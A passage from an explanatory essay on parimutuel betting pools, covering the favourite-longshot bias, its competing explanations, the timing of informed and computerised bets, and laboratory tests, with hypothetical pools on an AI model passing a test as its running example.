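- If u is at or above the critical value, everyone bets.

The critical value depends on the number of potential bettors and is always higher than the take.

The result that nobody bets when u is too low is a case of the no-trade theorem, which the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published in 1982. Suppose two people's beliefs differ only because of private evidence, and one offers the other a bet purely for profit. The other person's willingness to accept is evidence that the bet is bad for the person offering it, and the same is true in reverse. Once both take this into account, they can't both expect to gain on any terms, since one person's gain is the other's loss.

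In a pool, the argument can be put in terms of averages. Bettors as a group lose τ for every dollar they stake and get u in enjoyment. They are all in the same position before they receive their private information, so each must expect u − τ per dollar staked, which is a loss if u is less than τ. But people who bet only when they expect to gain, and whose expectations are correct, cannot lose on average. So if u is less than τ, nobody bets.

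People bet in real pools despite the take because they enjoy betting, have something to hedge or overrate their own judgement. Betting on a model's test score would probably be less enjoyable than betting on a race, so a take of 20%, which racegoers accept, could leave the pool almost empty. Having to leave a stake in the pool for years would put off still more people.

When only people with strong beliefs bet, the pool has fewer bets but each one is better informed. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at the start, and private beliefs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. If everyone bets on the side they favour, 75% of them pick the winner, as in an example from Ottaviani and Sørensen. If the take then rises until everyone whose belief is between 20% and 80% stops betting, only 40% of people still bet, but 90% of those pick the winner.

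The pool loses information, because the people who left knew something too. The pool share also becomes a worse summary of the information that is left. If four of ten interested people bet, three on yes and one on no, the yes share is 75%. But if each bet is independent evidence with odds of 9 to 1, the two extra bets on yes justify odds of 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that with two outcomes, favourites are always underpriced in this way and longshots overpriced when the benefit of betting is only just above the take.

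### Does the take cause the favourite-longshot bias?

In 1995, William Hurley and Lawrence McDonough gave a simpler reason why a take might lead to this bias. In their account, some bettors choose at random and others know the true probabilities. Without a take, the informed bettors would keep betting until the odds were correct, but the take makes further bets unprofitable before then.

Suppose a favourite has an 80% chance of beating the only other horse, and random bettors have put $50 on each. Without a take, informed bettors would profit from backing the favourite until it had 80% of the pool, which would require another $150. With a take of 20%, they stop when its share reaches 0.8 × 80%, or 64%, after staking about $39. At that point, a $1 bet returns an average of $1 on the favourite and 44 cents on the longshot.

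This calculation assumes that informed bettors compete with each other. A single informed bettor would stop after about $17, leaving the favourite at 57%, because every extra dollar lowers the payout on the dollars already staked. Ottaviani and Sørensen credit this point to a 1953 paper by Rufus Isaacs. The same reasoning would apply to an AI pool in which only one person had inside knowledge.

Comparisons between betting markets give the theory some support. *Do betting costs explain betting biases?* (Paton and Vaughan Williams, 1998) compared fixed-odds betting with spread betting, where the costs differ, and concluded that costs are at least part of the cause of the bias. A companion paper, *Why are some favourite-longshot biases positive and others negative?* (Vaughan Williams and Paton, 1998), used a model with two types of bettor to argue that costs, public information and the enjoyment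 of betting together explain why the bias is missing or reversed in some markets. Its evidence came from fixed-odds betting, so neither paper tested a pool directly.

Smith, Paton and Vaughan Williams (2006), in *Market efficiency in person-to-person betting*, matched British horse races across betting exchanges and traditional betting. They found that the exchange odds were efficient and the traditional odds were not, and attributed this to the exchanges' lower costs. But as Hanyu and colleagues point out, people on an exchange can also name the odds at which they are willing to bet, which nobody can do in a pool. Some of the exchanges' greater efficiency may have come from that.

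The bias can appear even without a take. In *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets*, Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer (2007) ran laboratory pools with no take and required every participant to bet, so costs could not have kept anybody out. The bias still appeared in two of the three versions of the experiment. It was absent in the third, where bettors also had to state their probabilities, which suggests that in the other two it came partly from how people made their decisions.

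A take alone is not enough to produce the bias either. Green, Lee and Rothschild (2019), in *Parallax and Tax*, found that the bias varied a great deal between American racetracks, and that at some, favourites and longshots gave the same average return. The difference was related to the "morning line", the odds that each track publishes as a prediction before betting begins. The final odds tended to overstate longshots' chances where the morning line did, and showed no bias where the morning line was accurate.

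Green and colleagues explain this with a model similar to Hurley and McDonough's, except that the uninformed bettors believe the morning line instead of betting at random. Informed bettors back the underpriced favourites late, but some of the bias remains because they still pay part of the take, even after the discounts tracks give high-volume bettors. The model predicted average returns closely with no adjustable parameters. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though comparing the same pool before and after a change in its take would test it more directly.

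Green and colleagues found that, across all the tracks, a dollar on a horse at 1/1, which pays $2 if it wins, returned 85 cents on average. A dollar on a horse at 30/1 returned 63 cents. The 1/1 horses were better value, but they won only 42.5% of the time, and an ordinary bettor needs 50% to break even. Whatever makes people overbet longshots, the take lets the error persist, because someone who knew the exact size of the bias and paid the full take would still have lost 15 cents on the dollar by betting against it.

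## Why are longshots overbet, and can the price be corrected?

Richard Griffith first described the favourite-longshot bias in 1949, and researchers have since found it in racing data from around the world, with few exceptions. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, measured it across all 6.4 million horse starts in American races from 1992 to 2001, about ten times as many as in any earlier study.

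| Bet | Average return per $1 | True probability divided by pool share |
|---|---|---|
| The favourite in every race | 94.5 cents | 1.15 |
| Horses at 4/1 to 9/1 | 82 cents | 1.00 |
| Horses picked at random | 77 cents | 0.94 |
| Horses at 100/1 or longer | 39 cents | 0.48 |

The last column assumes a take of 18%, which is within the usual American range. Since the average return is p(1 − τ)/s, dividing it by 0.82 gives p/s. On that assumption, horses at 4/1 to 9/1 had about the right share of the pool. A horse at 100/1, which pays $101 on a $1 bet including the stake, had a share of 0.81% but a true chance of only about 0.39%. The error is small in percentage points, but anyone using such a price to estimate the risk of a rare disaster would overestimate it by a factor of two.

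Snowberg and Wolfers found the same pattern in 2.7 million Australian starts and 380,000 British ones, even though bookmakers set the odds in Britain. Earlier estimates, going back to Griffith's, look much the same. The main exceptions are two studies by Kelly Busche, one of them with Christopher Hall, which found no such bias in about 5,300 races in Hong Kong and 1,700 in Japan. Hanyu and colleagues did find it in a much larger set of Japanese races from 2004 to 2023. In those races, the expected return on a 100-yen bet fell by 0.14 yen for each extra yen the horse paid per yen staked, so a bet on a horse paying 102 for one returned about 14 yen less on average than a bet on a horse paying 2 for one.

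### Love of risk or misjudged probabilities

In 1965 Martin Weitzman proposed that bettors know the true probabilities but enjoy risk. Most investors take bigger risks only for a higher average return, but at the racetrack the riskiest bets have the lowest average returns. This makes sense if people will pay extra for a small chance of a big win.

The odds show how much extra bettors would have to be willing to pay for a longshot. If losing the stake has a value of 0 and not betting has a value of 1, a bettor who is indifferent between keeping a dollar and betting it on a horse with a probability p of winning must value a win at 1/p. For the 100/1 horse with a 0.39% chance, that is about 259. Someone who cared only about average winnings would value the win at 101, the payout.

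Griffith had suggested that people overestimate small probabilities. In this view, bettors care only about average winnings, but they treat the horse's 0.39% chance as if it were 1 in 101, or 0.99%. Laboratory experiments support the idea by showing that people are bad at telling small probabilities from tiny ones. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made such findings part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles. A related suggestion is that bettors dismiss a constant fraction of their losing bets as bad luck, which would make them overrate longshots more because longshots lose more often.

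Odds and results from win bets can't show whether bettors overbet longshots because of how they value winnings or because they misjudge probabilities. Either explanation can fit the same data perfectly, because the curve for the value of winnings or for misjudged probabilities can take any shape.

Snowberg and Wolfers therefore looked at compound bets such as the exacta (the first two horses in order). They assumed that bettors who misjudge probabilities judge each part of the bet separately. Under that assumption, if a bet on A to win pays $5, and a bet on B to come second once A has won would pay $7, the exacta should pay 5 × 7 = $35 (ignoring the take). Bettors who love risk would instead see the exacta as just another longshot, and would accept the same poor value from it as from a bet to win at equally long odds.

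| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, misjudged probabilities | Average error, love of risk | Bets for which misjudged probabilities came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 28% | 34% | 58% |
| Quinella (first two in either order) | 70,169 | 36% | 39% | 54% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 57% | 100% | 71% |

The errors are percentages of the actual price. The calculation uses the chance that B comes second if A wins. Snowberg and Wolfers derived this chance from the odds to win, and got almost the same results when they estimated it from past races instead.

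They also tried to predict which of the top two horses had won, using the exacta and quinella odds from 60,288 races. Predictions that assumed bettors misjudge probabilities were positively correlated with the results, and those that assumed bettors love risk were negatively correlated. When a 4/1 horse and a 9/1 horse took the top two places, the exacta paid 39/1 on average if the 4/1 horse won and 44/1 if the 9/1 horse won. Someone who assumes that bettors love risk will think both exactas are terrible value, and will therefore underestimate the probability of whichever one happened.

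This is good evidence against love of risk, but weaker evidence for misjudged probabilities. Even the better model was wrong by 28% on exactas. The evidence also depends on the assumption that people judge the parts of a bet separately. Snowberg and Wolfers point out that people who misjudged the probability of the exacta as a whole would bet exactly like people who love risk.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, tested the same ideas on individual traders, using records from the exchange Polymarket that show who bought what. They studied 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. If a group of risk-lovers kept longshots overpriced, the losses should fall mainly on that group. The 10% of accounts with the strongest past preference for longshots made 26.6% of the next month's purchases below 10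 cents, by dollar value. But they lost 22 cents per dollar on those purchases, compared with 20 cents for other buyers.

Misjudged small probabilities don't explain the Polymarket data very well either. The largest errors were in the middle of the price range. Contracts at around 35 cents won about 6 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those at around 60 cents won about 7 points more often. Below 10 cents, the error never exceeded about half a point. Half a point is large for a contract priced at 1 cent, but the errors below 10 cents changed direction from one price to the next.

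### Private information

The bias can arise without any odd tastes or mistakes. In Ali's model, differences of opinion alone produce it, but only when one outcome starts as the favourite. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that private information can produce it even when all outcomes start out equally likely.

Suppose a pool takes bets on whether an AI model will pass a stated test, and yes and no are equally likely at first. Each bettor gets an independent signal that is right 60% of the time, and stakes $1 on the answer it favours. A bet on yes is then 1.5 times as likely if the true answer is yes (60%) as if it is no (40%). By Bayes' rule, each bet on yes multiplies the odds of yes by 1.5, and each bet on no divides them by 1.5. After n bets on yes and m bets on no, the odds are

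1.5ⁿ⁻ᵐ to 1.

With 100 bettors split 60 to 40, yes has 60% of the pool. But there are 20 more bets on yes than on no, so the odds of yes are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325 to 1, a probability of 99.97%. With three bettors split 2 to 1, yes has 67% of the pool, but the odds are only 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

| Bettors | Bets on yes and no | Pool share of yes | Probability of yes given all the bets |
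|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 67% | 60% |
| 5 | 3 and 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 6 and 4 | 60% | 69% |
| 50 | 30 and 20 | 60% | 98% |
| 100 | 60 and 40 | 60% | 99.97% |

The pool share depends on the ratio of yes bets to no bets, but the strength of the evidence depends on the difference between them. When a pool grows and the ratio stays the same, the difference grows, so the evidence gets stronger while the share doesn't change. Favourites in a big pool are therefore more likely to win than their shares imply, and longshots are less likely to.

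In a pool of many thousands of bettors, the yes share would almost always end up near 60% if the answer was yes and near 40% if it was no. Someone who knew how good the signals were could therefore infer from a 60-40 split, almost with certainty, that the answer was yes, but someone who read the share as a probability would give yes only a 60% chance.

Bettors don't correct this because they all bet at once, each knowing only their own signal. The pool has closed by the time the final odds show what the others thought. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the bias would disappear if people could change their bets after seeing the final odds. The theory fits the finding by Hanyu and colleagues that horses attracting late money did better than others with the same final odds.

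Real favourites are much less underpriced than in the 100-bettor example, even in pools with thousands of bettors. One likely reason is that real bettors' signals are not independent. Ottaviani and Sørensen allow for this by supposing that all the signals are about an intermediate fact, which is an imperfect guide to the outcome. Suppose the bettors have all heard rumours about the same internal trial of the AI model, and the trial's result predicts the official test correctly 80% of the time. With a 60-40 split among 100 bettors, the trial's result is almost certain, but the probability of passing the official test is only 80%. If the trial were right just 55% of the time, the probability would be 55%, and the pool share of 60% would be too high.

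### Thin pools and lotteries

With few bettors, chance strongly affects a horse's share of the pool. *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), an earlier version of their paper, illustrates this with signals that are right two-thirds of the time. If there are two bettors and both back the same horse, its share is 100% but its probability of winning is only 80%. With three bettors split 2 to 1, the favorite's share and probability are both 67%. With four split 3 to 1, its share is 75% and its probability is 80%, so the favorite is underbet, as in the usual bias.

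The number of bettors at which the bias changes direction depends on how good the signals are. If each signal is right with probability q, then for pool shares near 50% the usual bias needs more than

2 / ln(q/(1 − q))

bettors. This is about 5 bettors if signals are right 60% of the time, 10 if they are right 55% of the time, and 25 if they are right 52% of the time. Shares further from 50% need more bettors. With five bettors split 4 to 1, for example, the share is 80% and the probability is 77%.

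If bettors know nothing, no number of them is enough to make longshots overbet. An example is a lottery whose jackpot is split among everyone who picked the winning numbers. Suppose ten people each bet $1 on a number from 1 to 10, and three of them choose 7. The number 7 then has 30% of the pool but still only a 10% chance of winning. With no take, a dollar on 7 returns 33 cents on average, while a dollar on a number that nobody else chose returns a full dollar. The most popular numbers are always the worst bets, which is the reverse of the longshot bias. A larger crowd would even out the shares, but lottery designers usually make the number of combinations about as large as the number of players, so the shares stay uneven.

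The number of outcomes matters for the same reason. In a pool with twenty outcomes and thirty bettors, some outcomes will attract two or three bettors by chance, and those outcomes' shares of the pool will exaggerate how likely they are. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite several studies that fit this prediction. Peter Asch and Richard Quandt found that the bias was smaller or reversed in exactas and trifectas, which have many more outcomes per bettor. Two other studies found the same in races with few bettors relative to the number of horses.

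On Polymarket, bets on longshots lost 29 cents per dollar in the quarter of the market with the most previous trading, and between 4 and 7 cents in the other three quarters. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe note that this agrees with the theory, though they have no confidence intervals for these figures. Hong Kong is harder to explain, because its pools attract many bettors and Busche found no bias there.

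### Correcting prices with past results

The cause of the bias affects how to correct it. If everybody misjudges small probabilities in the same way, one correction might work for all pools. If the bias comes from private information, the correction depends on the number of bettors and the quality of their signals. In the signal example, a 60% share should stay at 60% with five bettors but be corrected to 98% with fifty. If the bias comes from differences of opinion, the correction depends on how much the bettors disagree.

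It is hard to tell from odds and results alone why longshots are overbet. Hanyu and colleagues simulated bettors who had private information but no unusual tastes or misjudgements. The simulation produced patterns like those that researchers normally attribute to bettors' preferences or to their misjudging probabilities.

A forecaster can also correct prices without knowing the cause, by comparing past prices with what happened. The standard method is logistic regression, which Le used on the exchange data. If p is the price and P is the corrected probability, the method assumes that

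log(P/(1 − P)) = a + b log(p/(1 − p))

and picks the a and b that would have given the lowest total log loss on past outcomes. Put in terms of odds, the corrected odds are the price odds raised to the power b and then multiplied by eᵃ.

If b is above 1, the correction moves prices away from 50%, which offsets the usual overbetting of longshots. If b is below 1, it moves them towards 50%, which offsets underbetting of longshots. The constant a raises or lowers all the probabilities to correct for yes winning more or less often than prices imply.

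For political contracts between two days and a week from settlement, Le estimated b at 1.83. A price of 70 cents means odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. Raising this to the power 1.83 gives odds of 4.71, or a probability of 82.5% (the 83% quoted earlier). This calculation sets a to 0. If a were −0.3, the odds would fall to 3.49 and the probability to 78%.

The correction was very different for other subjects, even with the same amount of time left before the result. These are the corrected probabilities for a price of 70 cents on Kalshi in the last hour of trading, again leaving out *a*.

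| Subject | b | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 76% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 72% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 67% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 64% |

Applying a correction learned from political contracts to weather contracts would make the weather forecasts worse. Le found that the estimates for some subjects poorly predict those for a subject left out of the fit. Even within politics, b ranged from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the Trump administration, depending on the time left, and from 1.19 to 4.02 for contracts on elections for governor.

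In the signal example, b depends on the number of bettors. For shares near 50%, b is about 0.6 with three bettors, 1 with five and 20 with a hundred. A correction based on big pools would therefore move the price of a three-person pool in the wrong direction.

The history also has to be long. Suppose a forecaster has results from n separate pools, all with a share of 70%, and wants to test whether such events happen 83% of the time. The standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.7 × 0.3/n), or 6.5 percentage points for 50 pools, so a gap of 13 points would be barely distinguishable from chance. Detecting a true frequency of 75% would take about 340 pools. Many bets on each question don't solve this, because all the bets on one question share the same outcome. The 4.9 million political trades on Kalshi that Le studied came from only about 850 separate events, and allowing for this made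 the standard errors roughly 50 times larger.

Even a long and relevant history may not help much. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied contracts on the daily high temperature in ten cities. Six hours before the day's peak, favourites priced between 75 and 95 cents were overpriced by about 10 percentage points, the opposite of the usual bias. They fitted a flexible correction to 1,585 events from December to May and tested it on 310 events in July. The average log loss fell only from 1.4450 to 1.4445, and none of their three measures of accuracy improved significantly. Most prices were already about right, so correcting the few bad ones barely changed the average.

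### The bias on Polymarket

Pools on AI milestones have no long record, so the nearest substitute is the record of Polymarket, an exchange that has settled many questions about technology. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated what buyers there would have earned by holding every purchase until the result. Their finding for longshots depends on how one averages the returns.

| Purchases and weighting | Return below 10 cents | 95% confidence interval | Return at 90 cents or more |
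|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, every dollar counts equally | −19.35% | −46.99% to +8.30% | +0.83% |
| All subjects, every contract counts equally | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% | +0.28% |
| All subjects, every event counts equally | +4.09% | +1.29% to +6.90% | +0.39% |
| Technology, every dollar counts equally | −18.91% | −42.29% to +4.46% | +0.85% |
| Technology, every contract counts equally | −20.68% | −35.74% to −5.63% | +0.82% |

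An event here is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in the 2024 presidential election. Suppose longshot buyers gained 50% in an event with a single contract and lost 20% on each of the nine contracts in another event. The average over the ten contracts is a loss of 13%, but the average over the two events is a gain of 15%. Something similar happened on Polymarket, where longshots tended to do worse in events with many contracts. They also did worse in events where bettors put a lot of money on longshots, which explains the large loss per dollar.

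The result also depends on the price cutoff for longshots. Raising it from 10 cents to 20 turns the gain per event into a loss of 4.9%. Sports contracts didn't show the usual longshot bias, which is surprising given the bias's long history at racetracks. Sports longshots gained 2.4% per contract, although the confidence interval includes zero.

For a forecaster, percentage returns make the errors look bigger than they are. The average longshot on Polymarket cost 1.17 cents, and a loss of 19% at that price means the true probability was about 0.94%. The difference may not matter to someone deciding whether an event is likely, but it matters more to someone comparing two very unlikely disasters.

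Part of Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory of bias in pools can't apply to exchanges because, as Le points out, exchange traders don't bet blindly against a final price that nobody has seen yet. Fees don't fully explain the bias on exchanges either, since longshots lost 5.2% per contract even in markets with no reported fee. Buyers who accepted a seller's price lost 31% per contract, while those who posted an offer and waited lost 3.5%. Paying an extra cent to buy at once is expensive when the contract costs only a few cents, and pools have no such cost.

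In technology, longshots lost money and favourites made money under both weightings in the table, though the longshot loss per dollar could be due to chance. This is some evidence that prices on AI questions would also be too close to 50%. But the category covers only 3,656 settled contracts on technology of all kinds, and its events averaged about four contracts each, so counting every event equally might change the result. A pool with a dozen poorly informed bettors could have the reverse bias, in which case moving its price away from 50% would make the forecast worse.

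## When does information reach the odds?

People who know the most about a pool's outcome have good reasons to bet last. An early bet gets the same final odds as a late one, and it can show other people what the bettor knows.

Suppose a pool has $300 on yes and $700 on no, and the take is 20%. Someone with good information thinks yes has a 50% chance and bets $50 on it. If nobody reacts, yes pays 0.8 × $1,050/$350 = $2.40 per dollar, so the bettor expects to get back $1.20 for each dollar staked. But if others see the bet on the board and copy it, adding $150 to yes, the payout falls to 0.8 × $1,200/$500 = $1.92, and the bettor expects to lose money, getting back only 96 cents per dollar.

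On an exchange, an early buyer gains when others copy the trade and push up the price, so informed traders have a reason to act quickly, especially if others might have the same information.

### Why small bettors wait

Peter Asch, Burton Malkiel and Richard Quandt suggested in 1982 that people with inside information would prefer to bet late. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The Timing of Parimutuel Bets*, worked out when this is true. In their model, casual bettors stake fixed amounts on two outcomes at the start. A very large number of informed bettors, each with a private signal and $1 to bet, then choose when to bet. The board shows the totals after each round, and nobody can cancel a bet.

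They proved that there is always an equilibrium in which every informed bettor waits for the last round. It is the only equilibrium if the two outcomes start out symmetric. To see why, suppose early bets on yes revealed good news about yes. Later bettors would then put more on yes and less on no, and both changes would lower the payout on yes. Anyone with good news about yes would therefore do better by waiting.

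One of their examples shows how little people can learn from the board. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at first, and casual bettors have put $1,000 on each. There are 1,000 informed people, whose private beliefs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, and the take is 15%. The board shows 50% until the last round. Then everyone with a belief above 68.5% backs yes, everyone below 31.5% backs no, and the rest stay out. If the true answer is yes, about 531 people back yes and 99 back no. This raises the yes share to only 58%, even though such a lopsided split makes yes almost certain.

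Bettors have to know the closing time for this to work. If betting might end at any moment, some informed people will bet earlier to avoid being shut out, and the others can learn from their bets.

### Why large bettors may hurry

A bettor with enough money to move the odds has to worry that someone else will bet first. In the earlier race, the favourite has an 80% chance, casual bettors have put $50 on each of the two horses, and the take is 20%. If two large bettors both know the true chance and bet at the same moment, each does best by staking about $12 on the favourite, for an expected profit of 86 cents. If one of them can bet first, the best stake is about $17. This lowers the payout on the favourite, so the other stakes only $10. The first expects to make 93 cents and the second 53 cents.

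Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that when several large bettors share the same information and can each bet once, either all of them or all but one will bet in the first round. They have no private information to hide, so waiting only lets a rival take the profit. This may help explain why a lot of money arrives early at racetracks, although many people probably just bet when it is convenient.

Early money doesn't necessarily add much information. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) found that the odds at American tracks follow the morning line (the track's prediction) until minutes before the start, when they shorten for favourites (which then pay less) and lengthen for longshots. Horses with a morning line of 1/1, which suggests a chance of about half, won nearly two-thirds of their races. A forecast based on the interim odds would have repeated much of the track's error.

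### Late money in Japan

The best evidence on timing comes from Hanyu and colleagues, who studied odds recorded about every five minutes for Japan Racing Association races from 2004 to 2023. Betting opens the evening before a race, but in a typical race only about 25% of the money has been bet by 20 minutes before the start. Nearly half is bet in the last five minutes.

Across 894,127 observations, horses whose odds had shortened in the last five minutes gave better returns than horses with similar final odds whose odds had lengthened. A 10% fall in the odds during those minutes went with an extra return of 3.4 yen on a 100-yen bet. For a typical horse, a 10% difference in the final odds went with a difference of only 0.24 yen.

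Suppose two horses both pay 5 for 1 when betting closes. Five minutes earlier, one paid 6.25 and the other about 4.17. The estimates imply that the first horse returns about 13.5 yen more on average for a 100-yen bet. At a payout of 5 for 1, this means its chance of winning is 2.7 percentage points higher, although both horses have a 16% share of the final pool.

In a simple comparison, changes in the odds between 30 and 5 minutes before the start had no consistent relation to returns. When Hanyu and colleagues put the last four five-minute intervals into one regression, horses whose odds shortened in the first three had slightly lower returns than others with the same final odds. One possible reason is that early bettors are mostly uninformed, so a horse whose share of the pool came from early bets has attracted less money from informed bettors.

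A small example shows why the final share can hide this. Yes and no are equally likely at the start. Ten casual bettors bet first, and their choices contain no information. Ten informed bettors follow, each with an independent signal that is right 60% of the time.

| Casual bets, yes and no | Informed bets, yes and no | Final share of yes | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 5 and 5 | 60% | 50% |
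| 5 and 5 | 7 and 3 | 60% | 84% |

A forecaster who uses only final odds discards information, at least in racing. The favourite-longshot bias also looked smaller once Hanyu and colleagues allowed for late changes in the odds. The return on a 100-yen bet then fell by 0.10 yen per extra unit of odds, instead of 0.14 yen. Corrections based only on final odds therefore mix up the size of the odds with when the money came in.

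Late bettors were slightly better informed than early bettors. A bettor who copied all the bets of the last five minutes would have got back more than 80% of the stake in 52% of races, compared with 45% for someone who copied all the earlier bets. The Japanese results can't prove that informed bettors were deliberately waiting, because useful news, such as how a horse looked on its way to the start, may have arrived late.

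### Computerised betting teams

In the United States, much of the late money comes from teams that bet by computer. Their programs estimate each horse's chance, compare it with the money in the pool and bet where the difference is profitable. According to Daily Racing Form's *Global Symposium on Racing* (2025), the teams account for about 25% to 35% of the American parimutuel market. They bet as close to the end of betting as possible because they need to know how their own bets will change the final odds.

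The teams also pay less than other bettors because tracks and betting platforms give them rebates, which return part of every stake whether it wins or loses. Suppose the take is 16% and a team gets back a hypothetical 8 cents per dollar staked. To expect a profit, an ordinary bettor must believe an outcome's probability is at least 19% higher than its share of the pool, but the team needs a gap of only 0.92/0.84 − 1, or about 10%. Rebates therefore make it worthwhile to correct smaller errors, which should make the final odds more accurate, though the corrections come too late for anyone who relies on interim odds.

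The resulting swings can be large. TrueNicks' *Santa Anita to Restrict CAWs Two Minutes Before Post* gives the example of Nanci Griffith, a horse whose odds fell from 18-1 to 6-1 in a race it won at Del Mar, California, in July 2025. With California's take of 15.43% on win bets, the horse's share of the pool rose from about 4.5% to 12%. The economist Marshall Gramm, in Thoroughbred Daily News' *NYRA Taking Aggressive Steps To Curb CAW Play In All Pools*, said that the last odds update changes the favourite in one race in five. At the New York Racing Association (NYRA), which had kept the teams out of its win pool for the last two minutes since 2021, this happened in one race in 25.

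Del Mar followed with a two-minute cutoff for win bets in July 2025, and Santa Anita did the same that September. The Breeders' Cup, a championship meeting held at Del Mar that autumn, did not use the cutoff. Its spokesperson said its multimillion-dollar pools were too big to have the problem, according to Horse Racing Nation's *Breeders’ Cup 2025 will not cut off computer bettors*. If so, late swings should be a greater concern in smaller pools.

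NYRA extended its restrictions to most other pools in February 2026. *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity* (McKenna, 2026) explains that computerised betting, which NYRA defines as anything faster than six bets per second, must stop one minute before the scheduled start. The teams can still bet after that at the speed allowed to everyone else, with no limit on bet size.

Daily Racing Form's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026) reported in May that, under the rule, NYRA's index of late changes in exacta odds had fallen from 5.95 to 2.59 and the teams' share of the money from 20–22% to 12–13%. Two of about 20 teams had left. The others now placed most of their bets just before the cutoff, so the rule had mainly made them bet earlier. The index measures how much the odds move, so it can't show whether the final odds became more or less accurate.

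Tracks can also give bettors a financial reason to bet earlier. In 2023 the Thoroughbred Idea Foundation, a racing think tank, reported, citing unnamed industry sources, that Del Mar's new rebates on win bets would be highest for bets made more than three minutes before the start and lowest for those made in the last two minutes. In Hong Kong, the foundation says, the teams spread their bets over the final minutes, so the public can see the odds change and follow them.

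Some bettors consider the arrangement unfair. Seven of them filed a racketeering suit over the teams' rebates and fast access, according to *Churchill Downs, NYRA Fight ‘Rigged’ Horse Betting Pools RICO Lawsuit* (Conneller, 2026). In September 2026 the track operators asked a judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that the bettors couldn't show that the system had caused identifiable losses. The operators have a financial interest in the teams. NYRA owns 20% of Elite Turf Club, a platform through which many of the teams bet, and the track owner 1/ST Racing owns the rest, according to *Public Questions Regarding Computer Assisted Wagering*, a letter to California's racing regulator.

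### Moving the interim odds on purpose

If interim odds influence people, someone might bet early just to change them. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) tested this at racetracks by placing bets of $500 and $1,000 and cancelling them before the race. He compared each horse he bet on with another that had similar odds beforehand.

The bets visibly moved the odds. They had a slight tendency to attract other people's money, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Camerer concluded that some bettors took the bets as a sign of information and others didn't, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. In his working paper two years earlier, he had taken the results as evidence that bettors did not mistake the bets for information at all. The published abstract is more cautious, since a net effect near zero can't rule out that some people were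 fooled.

Camerer's test is good evidence that a brief fake bet at the racetrack doesn't lead many other bettors to follow it. It is less reassuring for someone who reads the interim odds as a forecast, because the fake bets changed the displayed odds until he cancelled them.

Manipulating the odds costs money when bettors can't cancel their bets. Suppose an outcome with a true chance of 30% has $300 of a $1,000 pool, and someone bets another $400 on it to make it look like an even chance. At a take of 20%, the manipulator would lose $208 on average if nobody responded. People who knew the true chance could profit by betting on the other side, but only until the outcome's share of the pool fell to 44%, because the take would make further bets unprofitable. They would also have good reason to wait until just before the close, so the false 50% could remain on display for as long as the pool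 was open.

### A pool that stays open for months

Uninformative interim odds matter little in a racing pool because the final odds arrive only minutes later, but a pool on an AI milestone might be open for most of a year. An AI company employee who knew that a model was close to passing the test would have a strong incentive to wait until the last day to bet. Ottaviani and Sørensen ignore interest because their bettors wait only a short time, but over months it is another reason to delay. At 4% a year, a bettor who stakes $100 eleven months early forgoes about $3.70 in interest. For most of the year, the odds might reflect little more than casual opinion and forecasts already published in the press.

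Public news could reach the odds sooner if several large bettors raced to profit from it. An unpredictable closing date, or a price that rises over time, would also encourage earlier bets. But a company deciding in June whether to tighten its security could not assume that the June odds reflected what informed people knew then.

Closing the pool in June would give those people a deadline, but the odds would then reflect no news from July onwards. Leaving it open until the event is settled doesn't work either. A model could pass the test on any day, so the pool can't be timed to close just before the event, as it can for a race. Suppose the pool has $300 on yes and $700 on no when a company announces a pass. With a take of 20%, anyone who then bets on yes is sure of a profit as long as the total on yes stays below $2,800. At $2,800, yes pays 0.8 × $3,500/$2,800 = $1.00 per dollar, and the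 people who backed it months earlier get back only their stakes. People who expect this have little reason to bet early.

A sponsor could instead run a new pool every month, each closing before the period it covers. Racing offers a rough precedent, because a pool on the winners of two races closes before the second race's win pool does. The Thoroughbred Idea Foundation describes a horse at 7-1 in the open win pool when the closed pools already imply 2-1, and argues that tracks should publish the implied odds because the later drop in the win odds is predictable. Monthly pools would give readers twelve sets of final odds a year, but would split the same bettors' money among twelve pools. A question that attracts $12,000 a year would average $1,000 per pool.

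## How well have pools forecast in experiments and field tests?

Racing odds show how often bettors are right, but not how much of the bettors' information the odds captured, because nobody knows what information they had. In a laboratory, researchers give participants the information, so they can calculate the forecast that someone with all of it would make and compare the pool's forecast with that. Field tests lack this benchmark, but they use real questions, and researchers can compare the pool's forecasts with those people already rely on.

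### Pools on a hidden letter

Plott, Wit and Yang ran the first laboratory pools of this kind, in a simpler and a harder setting (*Parimutuel betting markets as information aggregation devices*, 2003). In the harder one, a computer picked one of six letters at random and students bet on which it was. Each student privately received three clues, each a letter drawn from an imaginary urn of 15 balls, with five balls for the winning letter and two for each of the others.

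A clue is therefore 2.5 times as likely to show a given letter if that letter is the winner. By Bayes' rule, a student with three matching clues should give that letter a 75.8% chance of being the winner. With two matching clues, the chance is 49.0%, and with three different clues, it is 23.8% for each letter shown. But ten students have 30 clues between them, of which about ten show the winner and about four show each other letter, so someone who saw all 30 could nearly always identify the winner.

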